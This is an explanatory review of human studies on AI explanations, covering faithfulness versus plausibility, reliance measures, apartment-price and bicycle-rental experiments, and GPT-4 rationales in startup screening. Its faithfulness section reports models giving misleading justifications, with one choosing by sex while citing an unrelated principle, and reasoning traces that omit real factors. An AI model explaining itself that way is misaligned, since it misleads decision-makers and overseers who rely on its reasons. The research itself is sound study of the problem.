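# When AI explanations help people and when they mislead or overload them: the evidence from human studies

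## How human studies test AI explanations

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. Most current systems learn from data, and what they learn can be millions of interlinked numbers that nobody can read as a reason. In lending, medicine and the courts, institutions often use the AI as an adviser and leave the final decision to a person. An explanation is anything that accompanies the AI's answer to convey why the AI gave it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe the usual hope that someone who sees the reasons can tell when to follow a suggestion and when to doubt it, for instance because the reasons make no sense.

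In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on people who make decisions with AI help. The studies used a wide variety of explanations, tasks and measures.

### Kinds of explanation

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and applies for a loan. The bank's model outputs a refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three reasons an applicant might want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change before applying again. A loan officer who has to decide whether to follow the model may also want an explanation, mainly to help judge whether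 the refusal is right. Many experiments put their participants in the officer's position.

The same refusal could come with any of these explanations. The $14,000 comes from Günther and colleagues; the other details are invented.

| Kind | What the officer or the applicant might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each input: account balance −30, income −8, age +3 |
| Heat map | A chart of her account over two years, with the months near zero in red |
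| Example-based explanation | Five earlier applicants with similar profiles, all of whom the bank refused |
| Counterfactual | "With $14,000 in the account, you would have received the loan" |
| Rule | "Balance under $14,000 and income under $60,000: refuse" |
| Visible model | The whole formula, with the weight on every input |
| Written explanation | A paragraph on why her savings are thin for a loan of this size |
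| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text that a language model produced before its answer |

Attribution scores from different methods look alike, but their meaning depends on the method used. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs similar to the case being explained, and reports the simple model's weights. SHAP calculates how much the output changes when a feature is added to the others, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Heat maps also show feature attributions, using colour to represent the scores.

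Counterfactual explanations state how the inputs would have had to differ, ideally as little as possible, to change the output, without describing the model's internals. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) compares a counterfactual for a refused loan with an example-based explanation (your profile resembles those of other refused applicants). The counterfactual seems far more informative, but the paper adds that nobody had yet adequately shown that people find counterfactuals comprehensible.

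### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the AI's answer, from its "plausibility", which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose the bank's model based its answer on the applicant's postcode, but a language model added to it wrote a paragraph about her savings. The officer finds the paragraph sensible and signs the refusal. Where the reasons carry legal weight, Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

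Real models produce such explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Across 18 models, most explanations were better than this, and they generally helped an observer predict what the model would do in a similar case. But between 5% and 15% were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. The observers were other AI models, so the study tested what information the explanations contain, but not how much a person, such as a loan officer, would learn from them.

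Reasoning traces can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer, even though they come before the answer and look like the work that led to it. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that traces can omit factors that affected the answer, and that models can learn to write irrelevant traces and still answer correctly.

Participants cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's process just by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking people how good an explanation is therefore measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an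 open problem, because the test results vary across tasks and models.

### The standard experiment

Researchers start with cases whose right answers they know, such as old loans that the borrower did or did not repay. They pair each case with an AI answer and make sure some of those answers are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and in about a third of them the researchers simulated the AI. Participants are then randomly assigned to decide without AI, with the AI's answer, or with the answer and an explanation. Random assignment evens out skill and attitude across the groups, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from what each group saw.

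To test whether an explanation helps, a study needs a group that sees only the AI's answer. Suppose loan officers judge 65% of cases correctly on their own, 75% with the AI's answer, and 75% with the answer plus an explanation. Without the answer-only group, the ten-point gain would appear to come from the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used the same three conditions in a two-choice task on real-world data and found a similar pattern. The AI's predictions tended to help, but adding explanations brought no specific improvement.

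The choice of comparison group also matters when studies measure side effects. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some groups saw AI suggestions that were right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they differed in how much evidence they needed before saying the theme was present. On a standard scale, this threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw only the suggestion than for people without AI, and 0.34 lower for people who also saw an explanation. More than half of the drop therefore appeared with the suggestion alone. The remaining 0.15 cannot be attributed to the explanation alone, because that group also saw cues about the AI's uncertainty.

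Comparing explanations with the AI's answer alone is sometimes too weak a test. A stricter test compares them with the answer plus the AI's confidence. Because confidence is a single percentage that takes a second to read, an elaborate explanation should improve on it. Bansal and colleagues used this stricter comparison with 1,626 participants on book reviews, beer reviews and law-school admission questions. People with AI help outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence figure.

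### What the experiments measure

The most common outcome measure is decision accuracy, the share of cases that participants get right in their final decisions. It is reported in 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. Accuracy alone doesn't show how participants used the AI's answers. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Discrimination is the share of right AI answers that a person accepts minus the share of wrong ones they accept. A participant who accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.30. Accepting every answer or rejecting every answer gives a discrimination of zero.

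Acceptance can also be a coincidence, as when the officer would have refused the loan without the model's advice. To measure the AI's influence, 20 of the 22 studies asked at least some participants to decide first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer or, for numerical judgements, measure how far they move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the second measure as "weight of advice". A drawback is that committing to an answer first makes people engage more deliberately with the decision, as Lai and colleagues note, and few loan officers work that way unless required to.

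When a task has no single right answer, a study can measure how much AI advice influences people but can't classify that influence as overreliance or underreliance. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension pot among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative AI portfolio, with or without a short rationale. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried through to people's final choices, and the rationale had no detectable effect on that figure.

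Forward simulation tests something else: the participant predicts what the AI will answer. An officer who foresees that the model will wrongly refuse a reliable borrower scores a point. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, treat success as evidence that a person understands the AI, with the caution that no single ability captures understanding in full. Here too a comparison without the explanation is necessary, since people can often guess the AI's answer from the case itself. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the room there was for it:

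gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 85% counts as 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. A negative value means the explanation made prediction worse.

The other measures are self-reports, in which participants rate their confidence in their decisions, their trust in the AI, or the helpfulness of the explanation. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust, which is an attitude, should be kept separate from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Ratings of all kinds often don't match performance. They are most useful for what only the participant can report, such as the mental effort a task took.

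### Persuading and informing

In a two-choice task, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, and final accuracy then depends on just three numbers. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that people accept, and w the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Then

final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

The first term counts the cases in which the AI is right and the person agrees. The second counts those in which the AI is wrong and the person overrules it. (With three or more options the formula gives only a ceiling, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.)

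Suppose the bank's model is right 80% of the time, and adding an explanation raises the share of correct advice that officers accept (r) from 0.80 to 0.90 and the share of wrong advice they accept (w) from 0.50 to 0.70. Their accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, while discrimination (r − w) falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The officers make better decisions, despite being worse at telling good advice from bad, because they accept more advice and most of it is correct.

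| Situation | a | r | w | Final accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 74% | 0.30 |
| Explanation that persuades | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Accepting everything | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.00 |
| Explanation that informs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 81% | 0.50 |
| Answer alone, weaker AI | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 65% | 0.30 |
| Explanation that persuades, weaker AI | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.20 |

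An explanation can therefore improve people's accuracy just by persuading them to accept more of the AI's answers, provided the AI is right often enough. If an explanation raises acceptance of correct answers from 80% to 90% and of wrong answers from 50% to 70%, people become more accurate when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time and less accurate when it is right less often than that. Two laboratories could measure identical effects on acceptance and publish opposite conclusions because one showed participants more wrong answers.

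Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had looked helpful in earlier studies because the AI was much more accurate than people, so almost anything that made people defer to it would have looked like a benefit. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI and its explanations 74.6%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their pilot study, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer slightly raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The main experiments showed much the same.

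Counting how often people follow an AI's advice doesn't show how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and whose advice people follow 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy could range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice they reject.

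Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, accordingly split the shortfall from ideal performance into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they defer too little, yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they defer too much. The split explains how both can be true. For the officers in the second row of the table, 14 of their 22 points of error come from accepting wrong answers, but they would still gain two points by accepting every answer. Guo and colleagues also observe that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the case and the AI's answer. Any value it has must therefore come from helping real people use the information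 they already have.

Higher discrimination does not prove that an explanation is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the AI is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight words, and would make better decisions without learning anything true about how the AI works. That might be good enough for the officer, but it would not help an applicant who wants to contest the refusal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people subject to a decision want to understand how it was made, whether or not it was correct.

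### Misleading information and information overload

An explanation misleads when it leaves people with a false belief about the AI or the case, even if it contains no false statement. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank advises an applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years, at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold at that age and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. Both assumptions may be true with a simple model, but either can fail with an irregular one, and she couldn't tell this from the explanation.

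The clearest evidence that explanations mislead people comes from experiments that vary only whether the explanation's content is correct, keeping its format and the AI's answers the same. If people shown the incorrect version accept more wrong answers, reject more right ones or predict the AI less well than people shown the correct version, the content caused the difference. Including a group that sees only the answers shows whether people would have done better with no explanation. A rise in acceptance alone is weaker evidence, because any paragraph of text may make an answer seem more authoritative, whatever it says, so it helps to ask participants afterwards what they think the AI based its answers on.

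Information overload occurs when people receive more than they can process and so miss relevant facts, and it can happen even when everything they receive is true. For example, the officer gets forty attribution scores and three pages of text, and overlooks that the model counted the applicant's income twice. To show overload, an experiment has to vary the amount of material while keeping it accurate, and find that people miss more of the model's errors as the amount grows. It also needs some sign of cognitive load, the mental effort that the task demands, such as longer decision times or higher ratings of effort. Without that, people might equally have missed the errors because they skipped the long explanation or were impressed by its length. The case for overload becomes much stronger if participants notice the errors when they get more time, fewer cases or a shorter text.

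## Apartment prices: a visible model and its unnoticed errors

When a model is simple enough to show on screen, its formula is a faithful explanation, because people see exactly what produced the answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing such a formula helps people use a model well. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and pre-registered each one, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The final version appeared in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Researchers often cite the paper for its surprising finding that people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its errors. They also cite the proposed cause, information overload, though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the finding itself.

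### Four displays of the same predictions

The participants were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. For each apartment, they saw eight facts: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most also saw a model's prediction.

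The researchers gave people a model that used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. The screen showed either the weight on each fact or only arrows running from the facts into a box labelled "model". Combining these options gave four conditions, and a fifth group worked without any model.

The two-feature formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

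For an apartment of 925 square feet with one bathroom, this comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added six more weights. With one exception, described below, the researchers used apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. Everyone therefore got the same advice about the same apartments, and only the presentation of the model differed.

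In experiment 1, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each. They then judged twelve new ones without feedback. For each new apartment, the people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the person's guess of it, e the person's own estimate and p the real price, the three measures are:

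simulation error = |m − g|

deviation from the model = |m − e|

prediction error = |p − e|

The 925-square-foot apartment sold for $925,000. Someone who expected the model to predict $1.2 million, saw it predict $1.0 million and then gave a final estimate of $900,000 would have a simulation error of $200,000, a deviation of $100,000 and a prediction error of $25,000.

### Ordinary apartments

Ten of the twelve test apartments had typical layouts. The averages for those ten in experiment 1 were:

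| What people saw | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

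People who saw the two-feature model's weights were far better than anyone else at predicting its output (forward simulation). With eight features, people who saw the weights did somewhat worse than people who didn't. An obvious reason is that most people can do two multiplications in their heads but not eight.

Being better at predicting the model's output did not make people better at estimating prices. People who saw the visible two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as far as people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights strayed from theirs. The researchers had expected the first group to follow its model most closely, which would have improved its estimates, since the model's average error on these apartments was only about $180,000. All four groups with a model were much more accurate than the group without one, and the largest gap among the four was $16,000,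 or roughly 1% of the average price.

People given the visible two-feature model said they trusted its predictions more than people given the hidden eight-feature model did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow the predictions more closely, and the difference in reported trust was no longer significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment.

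### The apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers used the last two test apartments to check whether people would catch a serious error. These two always came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it fail.

They invented apartment 12 to exploit a weakness in the formula. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom however small the apartment is:

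3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The bathrooms account for more than a million dollars of this prediction. The model would value the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. The eight-feature model made nearly the same mistake, and both predictions rounded to $1.5 million.

People who saw the weights had the cause of the error in front of them, and the researchers' intuition was that they would be better at correcting it. They turned out to be worse. Experiment 2 repeated the test with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had seemed so strange that people no longer trusted their own judgement. The result was the same. These are the average estimates for apartment 12:

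| What people saw | Experiment 1 (model: $1.5 million) | Experiment 2 (model: $150,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $1.25 million | $122,000 |

In experiment 1, people who saw the weights averaged about $1.43 million, compared with about $1.31 million for people who didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those in experiment 1 (p = 0.003) and experiment 2 (p < 0.001).

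The difference is still small compared with the error that all four groups shared. Apartment 12 has no real price, but a real apartment of 750 square feet with two bathrooms sold for $649,000. Unless a third bathroom adds a very large amount to the price, even the group that averaged $1.25 million was hundreds of thousands of dollars too high. People without a model gave lower estimates than all four groups, so most of the error probably came from seeing the model's prediction, and seeing the weights increased it.

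That real apartment was apartment 11, and it gave a weaker result. It is also the exception mentioned above, where the two models gave different advice. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million. People with visible weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction than people with hidden weights in either experiment, but their estimates were significantly further from the real price in both. These two results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the real price and the model's prediction can only move away from one by moving towards the other. The researchers suggest that two bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment may not be unusual enough to produce a clear effect.

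### Overload or anchoring

Experiment 3 did not reproduce the failure. It had a different purpose, which was to measure weight of advice, or how far people move towards the model's prediction. The 1,000 new participants first estimated all twelve prices before hearing of any model. Then they went through the apartments again, saw their earlier estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final answer. For each apartment:

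weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and ends at $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

The planned comparison showed no significant difference in how far people moved towards the model between the visible two-feature model (0.64) and the hidden eight-feature one (0.60). An appendix analysis comparing both visible models with both hidden ones showed that people who saw the weights moved significantly further (0.64 for both visible models, against 0.55 and 0.60 for the hidden ones). On ordinary apartments, moving towards the model was the right thing to do. On apartments 11 and 12, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model than people who didn't.

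Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes, which could work together, to explain why the failure had disappeared. One is information overload. The weights crowd the screen, and people fail to notice the odd combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. By overload, the researchers mean competition for visual attention rather than strain on working memory. In experiment 3, people had already looked at each apartment without the distraction of a model.

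The other proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency of a number already in view to pull later estimates towards it. In experiments 1 and 2, each person's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who saw the two-feature formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so the number on their screen was very high. People who couldn't see the weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In experiment 3, the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate, which did not depend on the model.

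Experiment 4 distinguished between the two explanations. The researchers dropped the step in which people guess the model's prediction, so that nobody could anchor on that guess. The 800 participants used only the two-feature model, with its weights either visible or hidden. For the two unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. One was apartment 12 again, and the other was even more unusual, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

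| What people saw | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer, again, to the model's inflated predictions than people who did not (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the message, this difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one (p = 0.10).

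These numbers are evidence against anchoring on one's own guess as the main cause. For apartment 12, the gap between visible and hidden weights in the two-feature model was $120,000 in experiment 1, when people had their own guess in front of them, and $110,000 in experiment 4, when they didn't. If anchoring were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk by more than $10,000. The comparison is rough, though, because the experiments also differ in other ways, such as the amount of practice.

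### How strong is the case for overload?

Once the message had pointed out the odd layout, seeing the weights did no further harm, which is consistent with the overload explanation. The researchers also reexamined the first two experiments, looking at ordinary apartments. People who saw the fullest display, with eight visible weights, were the worst at predicting the model, strayed furthest from it and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers take this as further support for the overload explanation.

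But there are other explanations for that pattern. Eight weights are hard to combine in one's head, even for someone who has noticed everything on the screen. The eight-feature model also subtracted money for each additional room. This corrects for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, but a layperson could easily take it for a mistake. The researchers mention that this may have made people follow the model less.

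A bigger difficulty is that people who saw eight visible weights gave lower estimates for apartment 12 than people who saw two, $1.38 million against $1.48 million, and experiment 2 showed the same order. If a crowded screen keeps people from noticing the layout, eight weights should do more harm than two. The number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment and only a barely significant one in the second, so the results neither support nor refute overload. Experiments with innovation proposals and medical scans vary the amount of explanation more directly.

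A third possibility is that people who can see a formula learn it and come to believe it. Before experiment 3, the researchers ran a small trial in which people estimated each apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and revised their estimate before moving to the next apartment. People with the visible two-feature model soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the weights and were adding $350,000 per bathroom themselves. That usually helps, since the formula is better than most people's guesses. For apartment 12 it would mislead them, even if they weren't overloaded. Someone could notice all three bathrooms, multiply by $350,000 and find $1.5 million reasonable.

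This explanation fits the data about as well. It would account for why the visible two-feature model, the easiest to learn, did the most harm. It would also account for experiment 3, because participants there gave their first estimates before they had any formula to learn. The researchers had considered a version of this explanation before experiment 1. They declined to predict which groups would do better on the unusual apartments because understanding a model might help people catch its mistakes but might also make them more inclined to follow it.

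Experiment 4 can't show whether people had missed the layout or had noticed it and trusted the formula anyway, because the message both pointed out the layout and asked people to take it into account. A participant who had already seen the three bathrooms and still trusted the formula could read the request as a hint that the formula was wrong in this case. The message also lowered the estimates of people who couldn't see the weights, from $1.32 million to $1.27 million for apartment 12, so its effect wasn't limited to people with a crowded screen.

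A record of what people looked at or thought would help, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not track eye movements, ask participants to think aloud or interview them. Even a simple question afterwards, such as how many bathrooms the last apartment had, would have helped somewhat. If people who saw the weights couldn't remember, that would favour overload as the explanation, whereas if they remembered well, it would favour belief in the formula.

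### The warning as a remedy

Whatever the reason, the message removed the extra harm from visible weights with almost no downside. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could train a second model to detect unusual cases and warn users about them. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, as in experiment 3, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. They did not test these suggestions as designs.

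The warning in the experiment was a best case, since the researchers already knew which unusual apartments the model would misprice and which facts to mention. An automatic detector would miss some of these cases and raise false alarms on others, and people may stop reading a warning that is often wrong. It would also not catch errors on apartments that look normal. Apartment 3 in the test set, an ordinary three-bedroom with two bathrooms, sold for about $560,000 more than the two-feature model predicted, a larger dollar error than on apartment 11. Even with the warning, people priced apartment 12 at $1.27 million.

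Although thousands of people took part, the study's evidence about missed errors comes from only three apartments, all of which the model overpriced because they had too many bathrooms. The statistical tests show that other people would probably react to these apartments in the same way, but not that people would react similarly to other kinds of error. The participants were also laypeople who received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. An estate agent might have noticed that the model's price for apartment 12 was wrong, whether or not the model's weights were shown.

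### A later test with bicycle rentals

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, also compared visible and hidden models, but to test whether visibility makes people more willing to use a model. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its predictions a little. Bohlen and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment with a new task and added a visible model.

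Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from the weather, the time and the type of day. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The model added up the separate effects of six features, and half of the participants saw charts of these effects before they started. The researchers also varied how much control people had over the model's predictions. Some had to use the predictions unchanged or not at all, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely.

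People chose the model about as often with the charts (63.9%) as without them (60.2%, p = 0.72). Their average error was 108.8 bicycles with the charts and 115.9 without, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.09). Being able to adjust the predictions had a larger effect than seeing the charts. People who could adjust them by up to 50 chose the model more often than those who couldn't change them at all (73.9% against 51.1%), and made smaller errors.

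| Control over the model's predictions | Average error with charts | Average error without charts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Unlimited | 96.6 | 102.7 |

The lack of a statistically significant result is only weak evidence that visibility has no effect. People who saw the charts had smaller errors at all three levels of control, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. The benefit, if real, is small. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, showing the weights did not improve accuracy on ordinary cases, and slightly reduced it when there were eight weights.

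The displays also differed. The apartment weights stayed on the screen beside each case, while the bicycle charts appeared once, before the task, and Bohlen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone studied them. Their result also has little bearing on the three-bathroom problem, because they compared average errors over 20 predictions, while in the apartment experiments the harm from visible weights was clearest on the few cases that the model got badly wrong.

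## Innovation proposals and medical scans: more explanation under a heavy workload

If explanations can overload people, the effect should be easiest to find among people who already have too much to read. MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds start-ups with a social purpose, received more than 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges, and its staff were struggling to screen them all. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a 2024 working paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether AI recommendations would help with first-round screening, and whether adding written reasons made a difference.

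### Two and a half minutes per proposal

The researchers drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 in a health equity challenge. They recruited 228 screeners, who made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject a proposal. Only 72 of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates. The other 156 were business undergraduates and members of a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates, although Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes all 228 as experienced evaluators.

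A proposal had to meet five criteria to pass. Three were factual: the product had to have reached the prototype stage, address the challenge, and rely on technology. The other two were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Lane and colleagues call these subjective because regular screeners said they judged them by opinion or gut instinct.

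The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, then used it to assess every proposal on each criterion. They counted a criterion as met only if GPT-4 put the probability at 75% or higher. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because the organisers wanted to reject more than half of the proposals. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and a written rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. Lane and colleagues warn that the rationales, though plausible, may not reflect how GPT-4 reached its verdicts.

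Screeners had 2.5 minutes per proposal, shown on a timer. Most people would need around four minutes to read five 200-word rationales, not counting the proposal itself. Yet screeners who saw the rationales took no longer to decide than those who didn't, so they must have skimmed or skipped much of what was on the screen.

### Where the rationales changed decisions

The table shows how often screeners made the same decision as GPT-4. Screeners without AI never saw its recommendations, so their column shows how often they and GPT-4 reached the same decision independently.

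| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject, for any reason | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation alone raised overall agreement by 19 percentage points, and the rationale added only two more. In a later abstract of the study, screeners with AI help were 19 points more likely to side with the AI, a figure that is easy to misread as the effect of the explanations.

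When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on a subjective criterion, adding rationales raised agreement by about a further 12 points (p = 0.006). The rationales made no significant difference to agreement when GPT-4 recommended rejecting on a factual criterion or passing the proposal. MIT Solve's own people followed the advice to reject about as often as the students did.

One possible reason is that a screener can look up whether a prototype exists but can't check in the same way whether a proposal is "good enough". Another is that agreement on factual criteria had already reached about 80%, which left less room for the rationales to have an effect. The result also comes from few cases, since GPT-4 rejected only 28 proposals, and only some of those on subjective grounds.

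### Wrong rejections and wrong approvals

Higher agreement with the recommendations is harmful only if they are wrong, and nobody yet knows which of these 48 ventures will improve health. The researchers therefore used expert judgement as the benchmark. In the 2026 version of the study, the benchmark came from four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a commentary by the technology firm Okoone. A wrong rejection is a proposal that a screener rejected but the experts would have advanced, and a wrong approval is one that a screener passed but the experts would have rejected.

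By this standard, recommendations improved people's decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales reduced wrong approvals but "substantially" increased wrong rejections. The researchers say the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the rationales had no effect on people's ability to tell good proposals from bad. Screeners passed 68% of proposals without AI, 62% with recommendations alone and 57% with rationales. Suppose that 50 out of 100 proposals deserve to pass, and that screeners pass 62, including 38 of the deserving ones. They make 12 wrong rejections and 24 wrong approvals. If they reject five more of those 62 at random, they will make about 15 wrong rejections and 22 wrong approvals. They have become stricter, like the people in Benk and Miller's word experiment who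 changed how much evidence they required.

Whether stricter screening is worse depends on what the organisation wants. MIT Solve was short of reviewers and wanted its screeners to pass fewer proposals. But no one reviews a rejected proposal again, while reviewers in later rounds can still reject a weak one that passes.

### How the researchers' conclusions changed

The 2024 working paper was fairly optimistic about AI in screening. It proposed that AI could filter proposals on factual criteria while people kept control of subjective ones, and that screeners should develop "AI interaction expertise", meaning skill in questioning AI output and using it well. Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) stressed the same skill when they presented the study at a conference. But a supplementary analysis using outside judges' ratings had already shown that people who saw only recommendations chose better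 proposals than people who also saw rationales.

By 2025 this had become the main point of the paper, now titled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The researchers argued that explanations meant to strengthen human judgement had made people defer more to the AI. They also reported that both groups with AI did better than people without it, and that adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions.

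In every version, people who saw rationales with the AI's recommendation did no better than people who saw the recommendation alone. It remains unclear whether they did better than people with no AI, because the versions differ on this.

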